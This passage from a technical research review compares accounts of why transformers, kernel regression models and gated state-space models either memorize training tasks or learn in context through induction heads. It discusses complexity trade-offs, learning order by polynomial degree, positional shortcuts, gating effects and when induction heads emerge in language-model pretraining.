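The learning rate schedule makes this result harder to interpret. Wurgaft and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion to 1/√t to reach memorization within a reasonable time. The learning rate summed over a long run then grows only as √t, so a process that needs twice the summed learning rate takes about four times as many steps. A memorization time that scales as K^0.7 at a constant learning rate would therefore scale as about K^1.4 on this schedule, so the superlinear growth doesn't contradict Nguyen and Reddy's exponent. Their exponent also describes a different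 stage, in which the model memorizes without a working induction circuit.

The formula also implies that memorization should eventually win at any K, unless the network lacks the capacity for it. The time t* becomes infinite only if ΔL reaches zero, and with a finite number of noisy tasks the memorizing predictor always keeps a small advantage. In the urn task, networks did drift slowly towards memorization even at high K. Wurgaft and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim by Raventós and colleagues that networks at high K only move away from memorization. If this interpretation is right, the regression experiments are weaker evidence for a true upper threshold than they seemed.

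Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off in *Dynamics of transient structure in in-context linear regression transformers*. They use singular learning theory, which deals with models where many different weight settings compute the same function. They measure a solution's complexity within a given architecture, roughly by how many effective parameters it uses. This is closer to what is difficult for a transformer than the length of a compressed Python file. But according to Wurgaft and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues can't estimate this complexity directly for the ideal predictors, so the explanation of task diversity and transience by Carroll and colleagues remains qualitative.

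### Learning with fixed features

Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training input. The similarity function, or kernel, stays fixed, and training only determines how much each training example counts. The model can't build an attention head or any other new internal feature. Yet *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows that such a model can learn linear regression in context and goes through the same phases as a transformer.

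Turnbull and Simon join a context's N inputs x_i, their labels y_i and the query input x_q into one vector and give it to the kernel. With d = 5 coefficients per task and N = 7 examples, the vector has 47 components.

The kernels they study learn simple polynomials of these components before complicated ones. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of components it multiplies together. Turnbull and Simon expanded the memorizing solution in this way and worked out what each degree contributes. The even degrees contribute nothing, which leaves:

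| Degree | What the model can use | Effect on its predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the average of the training tasks | it applies the same average task to every context |
| 3 | the spread of the training tasks, and labels from the context | it estimates the task from the examples |
| 5 | the skewness of the training tasks | it begins to favour particular training tasks |
| 7 | their kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are | it favours them more strongly |

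The terms that generalize have degree 3 because they multiply a label y_i, an example input x_i and the query x_q. Summing y_i x_i over the context gives a vector roughly proportional to the true coefficients, and its dot product with x_q gives a prediction. This works for new tasks as well as training tasks.

The higher degrees depend on irregularities in the particular set of training tasks. Turnbull and Simon draw the tasks from a Gaussian distribution, which is completely described by its mean and covariance. A finite sample from it also has some skewness and kurtosis by chance, and these distinguish the training set from the full distribution. A memorizing predictor that used only the sample's mean and covariance would become ridge regression. So a generalizing model is approximately one that has learned only the simple parts of memorization so far.

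### Three phases without circuits

Turnbull and Simon calculated the phases for d = 5, N = 7 and K = 16. At first the model uses only the average training task. Next it learns the degree-3 terms, and its error on new tasks falls almost to that of ridge regression. It then learns the higher-degree terms, which pull its predictions towards the nearest training task, and its error on new tasks rises again. Error on the training tasks falls throughout.

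Their kernel regression experiments agree well with the theory but stop at 50,000 contexts, before the last phase. The theoretical curves continue to 10^12. To observe memorization itself, they used networks with a frozen random first layer, which approximate kernel regression but can train on far more data. With d = 4, N = 5 and K = 8, error on new tasks fell below the memorizing predictor's after about 100,000 to a million contexts, then began to rise again at around 10 million.

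This theory also predicts a formation time. An ordinary kernel must fit about N²d²/2 irrelevant quadratic terms before it reaches the useful cubic ones, so the number of contexts it needs grows as N² and doesn't depend on K. The formation time of the two-layer induction head with separate item and label tokens also grows as N², but the cause is dilution in both layers. Turnbull and Simon avoided the kernel's delay in most of their experiments by constructing a kernel without the even-degree terms.

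Even at its best, a model that stops at degree 3 does somewhat worse than ridge regression. On average, its estimate is only N/(N + d + 1) of the way from the average training task to the true one, where N is the number of examples and d is the number of coefficients. That is 63 per cent for 15 examples and eight coefficients, and 96 per cent for 96 examples and three coefficients.

More training tasks help in this theory because chance irregularities shrink as 1/√K, where K is the number of tasks. In kernel regression, the number of contexts needed to learn a term depends mainly on the kernel and very little on the term's size. A larger K therefore mainly reduces the harm each memorizing term does. In the kinetic account, by contrast, a larger K slows memorization.

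### The same number of tasks with different statistics

If irregularities matter more than the number of tasks, a small but very regular set should be enough to teach a network to solve new tasks. Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks with three coefficients each, so that the tasks averaged to zero and were spread equally in every direction. A network with fixed random features learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and had not memorized the four after nearly a billion contexts.

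The long context makes this evidence less decisive. With 96 examples and a noise variance of 0.05, ridge regression has an excess squared error of only about 0.0016, so memorizing could reduce the error only slightly. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues would also predict a long delay when the possible improvement is this small. Turnbull and Simon also ran the experiment only once.

Their transformer experiment is more informative. They trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks for 300,000 steps, with eight coefficients and 16 examples per context. In every set, the tasks had an average of zero and the same covariance. The sets differed in their higher-order statistics:

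| Training set | Higher-order statistics | What the transformer did |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary Gaussian draws | chance skewness and kurtosis | generalized, then memorized |
| symmetric set, reduced kurtosis | no skewness, kurtosis cut to 30 per cent | generalized for longer before memorizing |
| symmetric set, no kurtosis | no skewness, almost no kurtosis | generalized until training ended |

The two symmetric sets provide the cleanest comparison. Each contains 128 tasks and their negatives, so the sets are the same size and have no skewness. Turnbull and Simon also kept the sixth-order statistics of both sets small. The remaining difference was in kurtosis, and it affected when the transformer memorized.

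Neither the number of tasks alone nor the size of the memorizing predictor can explain this result. A program could store either symmetric set as 128 vectors and get the rest by reversing their signs. That makes the symmetric sets about half as complex as the ordinary one, yet the transformers memorized them later or not at all. The formula could fit this result only if memorizing the symmetric sets reduced the training loss by much less than memorizing the ordinary one.

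For the kinetic account, the experiment means that memorization time doesn't depend on K alone. Nguyen and Reddy measured it for items with random labels, where K is the main thing that varies, but in regression it evidently also depends on how the tasks are arranged. The ordinary transformer also memorized without weight decay, so weight decay can't explain transience here.

Turnbull and Simon's theory doesn't fully explain the experiment either. In kernel regression, lower kurtosis reduces the harm from memorizing but shouldn't delay it much. Part of the observed delay may arise because a smaller rise in error becomes visible later. Feature learning may also contribute, since a transformer can build features faster when they reduce the error more.

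### An exactly solvable case

In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026), every step of training has an exact solution. The model is one layer of linear attention, trained on P sequences that each come from a different regression task. Its output depends linearly on its trainable weights, so the squared error is a quadratic function of them. Training then splits into independent directions. The weight z_i along direction i approaches its final value z_i* as

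z_i(t) = z_i* + (z_i(0) − z_i*) e^(−Λ_i t),

where Λ_i is the curvature of the loss in that direction, including any weight decay. Each direction has its own speed, and progress in one doesn't affect the others.

The number of training tasks determines how many directions in weight space are slow to learn. In a simplified version, inputs with D components give D² weights. With D = 20 and 200 training tasks, the data provide no curvature, and so no information, along half of the 400 directions. As the number of tasks approaches 400, these flat directions disappear, but many of the remaining ones have curvature close to zero and take very long to learn.

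Bai and Huang also add random noise to the gradient, which turns training into Langevin dynamics. After a long time, the weights follow a probability distribution proportional to e^(−loss/temperature), where the temperature is the strength of the noise. This distribution is a Bayesian posterior whose prior comes from weight decay, so in the long run, training this simple model is exactly equivalent to Bayesian updating. However, the prior penalizes large weights rather than long descriptions.

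We can't use the linear attention model to determine how transformers choose between the two solutions. As Turnbull and Simon point out, linear attention can't represent the memorizing predictor, which needs exponentials to single out one training task. The model can overfit its training sequences, but it can't first generalize and then switch to retrieving stored tasks.

### Which observations separate the accounts?

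All the accounts that include both solutions predict memorization at low K and generalization at high K for a fixed amount of training. They also allow generalization to fade if memorizing gives a lower training loss. Replicating these two findings on another task therefore does little to choose between them. Other observations are more useful:

| Observation | Race between circuits | Fit against complexity | Learning by degree |
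|---|---|---|---|
| a delay before generalization that depends on N | predicted | outside the formula | predicted for regression |
| runs on the same data that end in opposite solutions | predicted | not predicted | not predicted for kernel regression |
| a threshold that moves when only the induction head learns more slowly | predicted | possible only with refitted constants | plausible |
| later memorization at the same K after changes to the tasks' statistics | not predicted | not predicted | predicted |

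In the item-label and Markov-chain tasks, most runs near the threshold either form the induction circuit early or don't form it at all. This split is hard to explain without some kind of feedback. Kernel regression has exactly one solution for a given dataset, so under that theory two runs on the same data can't end differently. Under the Bayesian formula, a network at the boundary would mix both predictors equally.

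Slowing only the induction head changes neither the losses of the ideal predictors nor their compressed sizes, so a theory based on those two quantities does not predict that the threshold would move. Learning by degree can explain such a shift more easily. A network whose features change little during training behaves like kernel regression, with a kernel that depends on the network's gradients. Reducing some of those gradients would delay learning the functions that rely on them.

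Learning by degree is thus also an explanation based on learning speed, but it involves no contest between two complete solutions. In regression, the degree-3 terms and the higher terms explain different parts of the answer, so learning one part leaves the error in the other unchanged. Competition for error matters most when the solutions are redundant, as in the item-label task, where either circuit can supply the whole answer.

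The same difference reveals a result that the Bayesian formula doesn't explain. In Nguyen and Reddy's original task, perfect matching and perfect memory both have zero loss, so ΔL is zero for every K and the formula favours the shorter, generalizing predictor however long training lasts. But their transformer memorizes when K is far below 10,000. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this case by adding noise to the items, which makes a stored item a better guide than one noisy copy.

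A real attention head never becomes perfectly sharp, so ΔL might be slightly above zero. But the formula would still have to explain how the threshold rises with context length, which Nguyen and Reddy predicted correctly.

### From regression to token matching

Turnbull and Simon expect generalizing solutions to be low-degree parts of memorizing ones in other tasks too, but they show this only for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. A rough calculation suggests that it isn't true for the item-label task.

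A degree-3 rule can match items imperfectly. It multiplies each context label by the similarity between its item and the query, then sums the products. With 100 pairs and 63 components per item, the correct label contributes about 1 to the sum, and the other 99 contribute random noise with a standard deviation of √(99/63), or about 1.25. The rule would be right about 79 per cent of the time on new items. Cubing each similarity reduces the noise to about 0.08 and makes the rule almost perfect, but raises its degree to 7.

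Memorizing needs a lower-degree polynomial than precise matching does. It uses only the query, and a polynomial can fit random binary labels for up to about twice as many items as it has coefficients. For a query with 63 components, degree 2 is enough for about 4,000 items and degree 3 for about 90,000. Over the whole range that Nguyen and Reddy tested, precise matching is therefore more complicated than memorizing. This difference in complexity doesn't suggest a sharp switch near 10,000 items. The matching solution also isn't a simplified version of the memorizing one, because the memorizing solution ignores the context.

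Markov chains look more like regression. If each state at each position has its own 0-or-1 component, the 1-Gen prediction has degree 1 because it adds up occurrences of single states. Counting how often a particular state, such as state 7, has followed the current one requires products of three components: the current state, an earlier occurrence of it and the state that came next. The main part of 2-Gen therefore has degree 3, which matches the order in which networks learn the two.

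The simplest part of 1-Mem combines the current state with one state from the context, so it has degree 2. That would place 1-Mem between 1-Gen and 2-Gen. The chain-specific part of 1-Mem should shrink as the number of chains K grows, which might explain why networks go through 1-Mem only when K is small. Nobody has worked out the full theory for this task, and dividing by the counts adds terms of higher degree.

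Turnbull and Simon's experiment could be repeated with two sets of chains that have the same K and the same averages and covariances of their transition probabilities, but different higher-order statistics. If their theory carries over, models should memorize the two sets at different times. Measuring when the induction head forms in models trained on each set would also show whether those statistics affect the lower threshold or only the later return of memorization.

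## How far does the account extend beyond these small tasks?

In most of the experiments so far, an induction circuit competed with answers stored in the weights of a small transformer trained on artificial data. Other studies replace the stored answers with a rule about positions, the transformer with a different kind of network, or the artificial data with ordinary text.

### A rival that depends on position

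Suppose a special token, the trigger, appears twice in a sequence, and after the second trigger the network has to output the answer, which is the token that followed the first. An induction head can do this wherever the triggers are. But if there are ℓ irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and another ℓ between the answer and the second trigger, the answer is always halfway between the start of the sequence and the second trigger. With ℓ = 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A network can then learn to attend to position 5 from position 9 without comparing any tokens.

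In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out which rule a one-layer transformer learns. One layer is enough because they add the previous token's identity to the input at each position. All weights start at zero. They train the model with one large gradient step on the value matrix, followed by one on the attention weights.

Untrained attention is uniform, so each position gets a share of 1/(2ℓ + 3) at the second trigger. Training on a sequence with gap ℓ therefore adds two links of about that strength to the attention weights: a positional link from position 2ℓ + 3 to position ℓ + 2, and a trigger link from the trigger to any position that follows the same token. The positional link helps only with gap ℓ, while sequences with every gap strengthen the trigger link.

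If a fraction q_ℓ of the training sequences has gap ℓ, the strongest positional link is proportional to the largest q_ℓ/ℓ, and the trigger link to the sum of all of them. Kawata and colleagues call the quotient the max-sum ratio:

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ).

With M different triggers, each trigger link learns from only 1/M of the sequences, so the induction head prevails when R is below a threshold of order 1/M. The proof gives two bounds of this order. If R is below the lower bound, the network copies correctly for every placement of the triggers that fits within the maximum length. If R is above the upper bound, it fails for some placements.

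| Gaps in training, all equally common | R |
|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 |
| 13 to 18 | 0.20 |
| 3 to 15 | 0.18 |

Widening the range of gaps or moving the same range to longer sequences lowers R. Short sequences dilute attention less, so the shortest gap produces the strongest positional link, but this advantage shrinks when all the gaps are long. If the threshold were exactly 1/M, a network with ten triggers would need a range of gaps starting at 1 to extend to about 12,400, whereas a range from 10 to 26 would be enough.

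Longer contexts thus favour the induction head here, although they hinder the matching head in the item-label task. Dilution slows the matching head but not the MLP it competes with, because the MLP memorizes labels and doesn't have to find anything in the context. The induction head competes with a positional rule, which is also an attention pattern, so dilution slows both equally and gives neither an advantage.

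The two rules give different answers when the triggers move. If one irrelevant token comes before the first trigger and five follow its answer, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is now at position 3. The positional rule still returns the token at position 5. In experiments with shifted triggers, accuracy rose with the range of training gaps, and networks with more triggers needed a wider range. Many of the errors were tokens that a positional rule would pick. A three-layer transformer trained with AdamW showed the same trend, with a more gradual transition. All these test sequences had total lengths within the training range, so only the proof supports the claim about longer sequences.

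The result supports one part of the kinetic account. If every sequence trains one solution, a competing solution that the network has to learn piece by piece falls behind as the number of pieces grows. But the theory covers only a single step on the attention weights, so neither rule can reduce the error that drives learning of the other. It therefore explains which rule grows faster at the start, but doesn't test whether that rule then slows the other's growth.

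### An early solution without a race

An induction head can also form late for reasons unrelated to competition. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-layer transformer with two separate outputs. One output has to reproduce the token two places before the current one, which is a 4-gram rule because the prediction depends only on the last three tokens. The other has to reproduce what an induction head would return. The 4-gram part has r times the weight of the induction part in the target.

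Training goes through four phases:

1. The 4-gram loss falls by at least 99 per cent, while at least 99 per cent of the induction loss remains.
2. The induction loss stays on a plateau.
3. The induction head emerges and its loss drops abruptly.
4. Both losses approach zero.

For a context of N tokens, the plateau lasts for a time proportional to

(1 + r)² N log(1/σ)/w²,

where σ is the small initial value of the weights and w sets how sharply the target induction head matches tokens. The logarithm appears because the matching score is a product of a query weight and a key weight. Each grows in proportion to the other, so both start slowly. The 4-gram head relies on a single position weight, which starts to move at once. The other factors reflect how little the induction part contributes to the loss at first. Raising r from 1 to 3 quadruples the length of the plateau.

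The two heads write to different outputs, and Wang and colleagues show that their learning dynamics are independent, so learning the 4-gram rule doesn't slow the induction head. A larger r delays the induction head only because it shrinks that head's part of the target. Wang and colleagues also trained the first layer in advance and froze it, so the plateau doesn't include the time the two layers would need to develop together.

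Language models, too, learn which tokens tend to follow one another before they form induction heads. This order alone is not evidence of a race between the two solutions, since it also appears in a network where they don't interact.

### Memorization in state-space models

A state-space model reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Many of these models, including the widely used Mamba family, use a gate that shrinks the old summary at each step, so earlier tokens fade. *On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this fading can make a model memorize first, even when its summary is large enough to hold the context.

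Their task resembles the item-label task and also has K items, but each label in the context flips with probability ε, and the network has to return the label as shown. A network that has only memorized the usual labels can therefore be right only a fraction 1 − ε of the time.

In a simplified model, the copy of the query reaches the output with strength

α = exp(−Δ e^λ),

where Δ is its distance from the query and λ is a trainable number that sets the strength of gating. The starting value of α is α₀. (Neither α nor λ is related to the earlier quantities with the same names.) With e^λ = 0.1, α is 0.37 for a copy 10 positions back and 0.007 for one 50 positions back.

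If the query's label has not flipped, the score of the correct answer is

(1 + α)u + αv.

The first term comes from memorization, where u is the strength of the item's stored label. The second comes from retrieval, where v is the weight given to the label read from the context. Strong gating barely affects memorization because the query itself enters the summary last and at full strength. Retrieval suffers twice, since α scales both the label's effect on the answer and the gradient that trains v. Memorization has a different handicap, because each item supplies only 1/K of the training signal. At the start, the retrieval term grows faster than the memorized term by a factor of

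Kα²/((1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²).

Retrieval and memorization are learned equally fast when α is about √((1 − 2ε)/K). With ε = 0.1 and e^λ = 0.1, retrieval is learned faster only if the copy lies within about 35 positions of the query for 1,000 items, or about 47 for 10,000. More items favour retrieval, as in Nguyen and Reddy's work, but the number required grows exponentially with distance, whereas their threshold grows only as about N^1.4.

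### Why the model eventually escapes

When α₀ is very small, the model memorizes the labels long before v has grown, but the flipped labels still cause errors that memorization cannot remove. Even when the stored labels are as good as possible, the model gives the wrong answer an average probability of 2ε(1 − ε). For ε = 0.1 this is 0.18, compared with 0.5 at the start, so the model still has a substantial error from which to learn retrieval.

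At first v grows at a rate proportional to α₀. As it grows, reading the context becomes more useful, so gradient descent weakens the gating and α rises. A higher α in turn makes v grow faster. This feedback becomes noticeable once v reaches about 1/log(1/α₀), and getting that far takes most of the time. The escape time is therefore of order

1/(α₀ log(1/α₀)).

Reducing α₀ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the escape take nearly seven times as long. Doubling the distance to the copy squares α₀, so an α₀ of 0.01 becomes 0.0001 and the escape takes 50 times as long. The derivation assumes orthogonal items and completed memorization, and it drops a small term from the equation for α. In trained versions of the simple model, the measured escape times closely followed the predicted scaling.

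In the one-layer transformer, by contrast, a matching head that loses the race below K* never forms, mainly because the data differ. Labels never flip in Nguyen and Reddy's task, so the error summed over training stays finite. Flipping some labels would make this sum grow without limit, as the changing labels do in the Omniglot task, so the head should eventually form in their transformer too. In the state-space model, rarer flips make the escape slower. At ε = 0.01 the leftover error is nine times smaller than at ε = 0.1, so the escape takes roughly nine times as long. At ε = 0 the proof no longer applies.

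### Testing full Mamba models

Tong and colleagues then trained Mamba models on lists of up to 512 keys and values, each eight tokens long. Every key had a usual value, but each token of that value changed with probability 0.1. A model that has only memorized the usual values gets all eight tokens right 43 per cent of the time. Models that started with weak gating soon reached perfect accuracy. Models that started with stronger gating stayed at 43 per cent for longer, and those with the strongest gating never rose above it during training.

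These models have the same architecture and differ only in the starting strength of their gating, so a storage limit doesn't explain why some of them fail. The agreement with the formula is less convincing. Tong and colleagues report that the escape time grew roughly in proportion to the factor multiplying e^λ, but by their definition α₀ falls exponentially with this factor, so the simple theory predicts a much steeper rise. Mamba has many heads with their own decay rates, and the slowest-decaying ones might make the escape easier, but this is a guess.

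A task with logical rules gives some evidence that retrieval can also limit memorization. The model had to choose a rule from a list and output its name. Most names stayed the same throughout training, so it could memorize them, but a tenth of the rules on each list received new names. Models with strong gating relied on memorized names for longer. Models with very weak gating learned retrieval early and never fully memorized the names, as the kinetic account predicts.

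The team also changed the gating of pretrained Mamba models with 1.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them to call software tools listed in the prompt. Models with weaker gating were moderately more accurate and made fewer calls to tools that weren't on the list. This suggests the effect matters in practice, but the experiment didn't measure how fast the models learned either solution.

Weak gating makes the model less accurate in long contexts because the summary accumulates noise from irrelevant items. Without any fading, the simple model's error with d-component items and N context pairs is approximately Φ(−√(d/(N − 1))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 64 components and 257 pairs, the error is about 31 per cent. The gating that helps the model memorize first also lets it handle sequences longer than its training sequences, provided the relevant item is close to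 the query.

### Induction heads in language-model pretraining

In-context learning can persist in a 12-layer transformer trained on labeled drawings, but that task has little in common with predicting text. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They also analysed six public Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

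To find when induction heads form, they used the prefix-matching test of Olsson and colleagues and tracked the score of each model's best head. This score stays low, rises abruptly and then levels off. Aoyama and colleagues fitted three straight lines to the curve and took the end of the first as the moment of emergence. Over 35 models, the number of training updates before that moment was approximately

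U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 N^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences per update and N is the context length in tokens. With 16 sequences per update, this gives about 6,600 updates for a context of 256 tokens and 2,800 for a context of 1,024.

The reported correlation between predicted and observed emergence, measured in tokens, is 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because converting updates to tokens multiplies both the predicted and observed values by B × N, which varies enormously across the models. Cross-validation is a better guide, and there a formula fitted to four fifths of the models explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variance in the number of updates for the rest.

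Model size had no detectable effect on when the heads formed. If memorization were delaying them, larger models might be expected to form them later, since they may memorize faster. But a larger model could also learn both solutions faster, so the missing effect of size is only weak evidence that memorization wasn't delaying the heads. The heads also form early, after about 820 million tokens for Pythia's settings according to the formula, and the GPT-2 models saw each part of their training text only once, so they had little chance to memorize particular passages first. Pretraining at this stage may lie far above any threshold for memorization, where the kinetic account predicts that the head forms at its own speed.

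### Which repetitions matter

An induction head is useful only if pairs of tokens recur within a context. Aoyama and colleagues separate this recurrence into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

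The team generated text from the pair statistics of real web text, controlled both quantities in the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 models. The fitted boundary between models with and without induction heads was

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

Induction heads need a reliability of about 0.2 to form at a frequency of 0.5, but about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produced induction heads, but a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 did not, although both give the same number of repeated pairs. This is probably because copying is a poor strategy when it is wrong nine times out of ten, however often the opportunity arises.

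These data all came from a single table of transition probabilities (K = 1). A network that could predict everything from that table should memorize it and have little use for an induction head. Induction heads still formed when repetition was frequent and reliable enough, because the added repetitions depended on the particular sequence and the network couldn't predict them from the table.

### Why longer contexts help in one case and hurt in another

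In the toy tasks, a longer context usually delays the induction circuit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* even finds a quadratic delay. In pretraining, Aoyama and colleagues find that doubling the context reduces the number of updates by about 35 per cent. They explain the difference by three effects of a longer context:

- Each update uses more tokens, which should make the gradient more accurate.
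- The context contains more repeated pairs. In their web text, going from 64 to 1,024 tokens raised the frequency from 0.17 to 0.46 and the reliability from 0.07 to 0.14.
- The right position is harder to find among more distractors.

The quadratic derivation has one query per sequence and shows each item once before it, which leaves mainly the third effect. In ordinary text, the model predicts a token at every position, and the first two effects seem to dominate. The first probably matters most for timing. When the team varied the share of 64-token passages that contained repeated pairs, the number of repetitions affected how steeply the attention score rose but had no clear effect on when it began to rise.

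Whether induction heads form earlier with a longer context also depends on whether time is measured in updates or tokens. Doubling the context reduces the number of updates needed before the heads form, but it doubles the tokens in each update, so the model needs about 30 per cent more tokens in total.

The benefit may not continue indefinitely. With 128 sequences per update, the heads may emerge later again at the largest context lengths tested (up to 4,096 tokens). Aoyama and colleagues suggest that this happens because the first two effects level off while retrieval keeps getting harder, but they treat both the reversal and the explanation as tentative.

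### Measuring both solutions in one training run

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked both memorization and the formation of an induction circuit through language-model pretraining. The closest is *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), which tests successive checkpoints of the OLMo3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and the Apertus models (8 and 70 billion). On prompts where a memorized pattern and the context support different answers, the models switch back and forth between the two during training. An OLMo3 checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens generalized consistently better than a later one at 4.9 trillion. The corresponding Apertus results on ten common datasets remained stable, so ordinary benchmarks can miss such changes.

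This hopping differs from the toy tasks, where one solution usually replaces the other once. The simple kinetic account predicts that one solution will dominate permanently or gradually give way to the other, not that they will alternate repeatedly. But the study measures the model's answers, which can change without the model gaining or losing a circuit. If both solutions are present and similarly strong, a small change in their relative strength is enough to change the answer.

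Two other studies look inside models during training, but they compare different ways of using the context and do not measure memorization. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) finds that, between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, attention heads in OLMo-2 7B that support a correct answer overtake heads that copy an answer already shown. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the same model can copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint examined, after 42 billion tokens, but learns to find labels by class only much later. Induction heads probably formed long before 42 billion tokens, so these checkpoints can't show what competed with them.

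In large models, in-context learning isn't a reliable sign of an induction head either, because function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in a prompt, can also support it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that the two sets of heads barely overlap, although heads with high induction scores tend to have high function-vector scores too. To measure both memorization time and when induction heads form, researchers would therefore have to track the heads themselves, using frequent checkpoints within the first few billion tokens. They would also need to repeat a known set of facts at controlled rates in the training text so that they could vary the memorization time.
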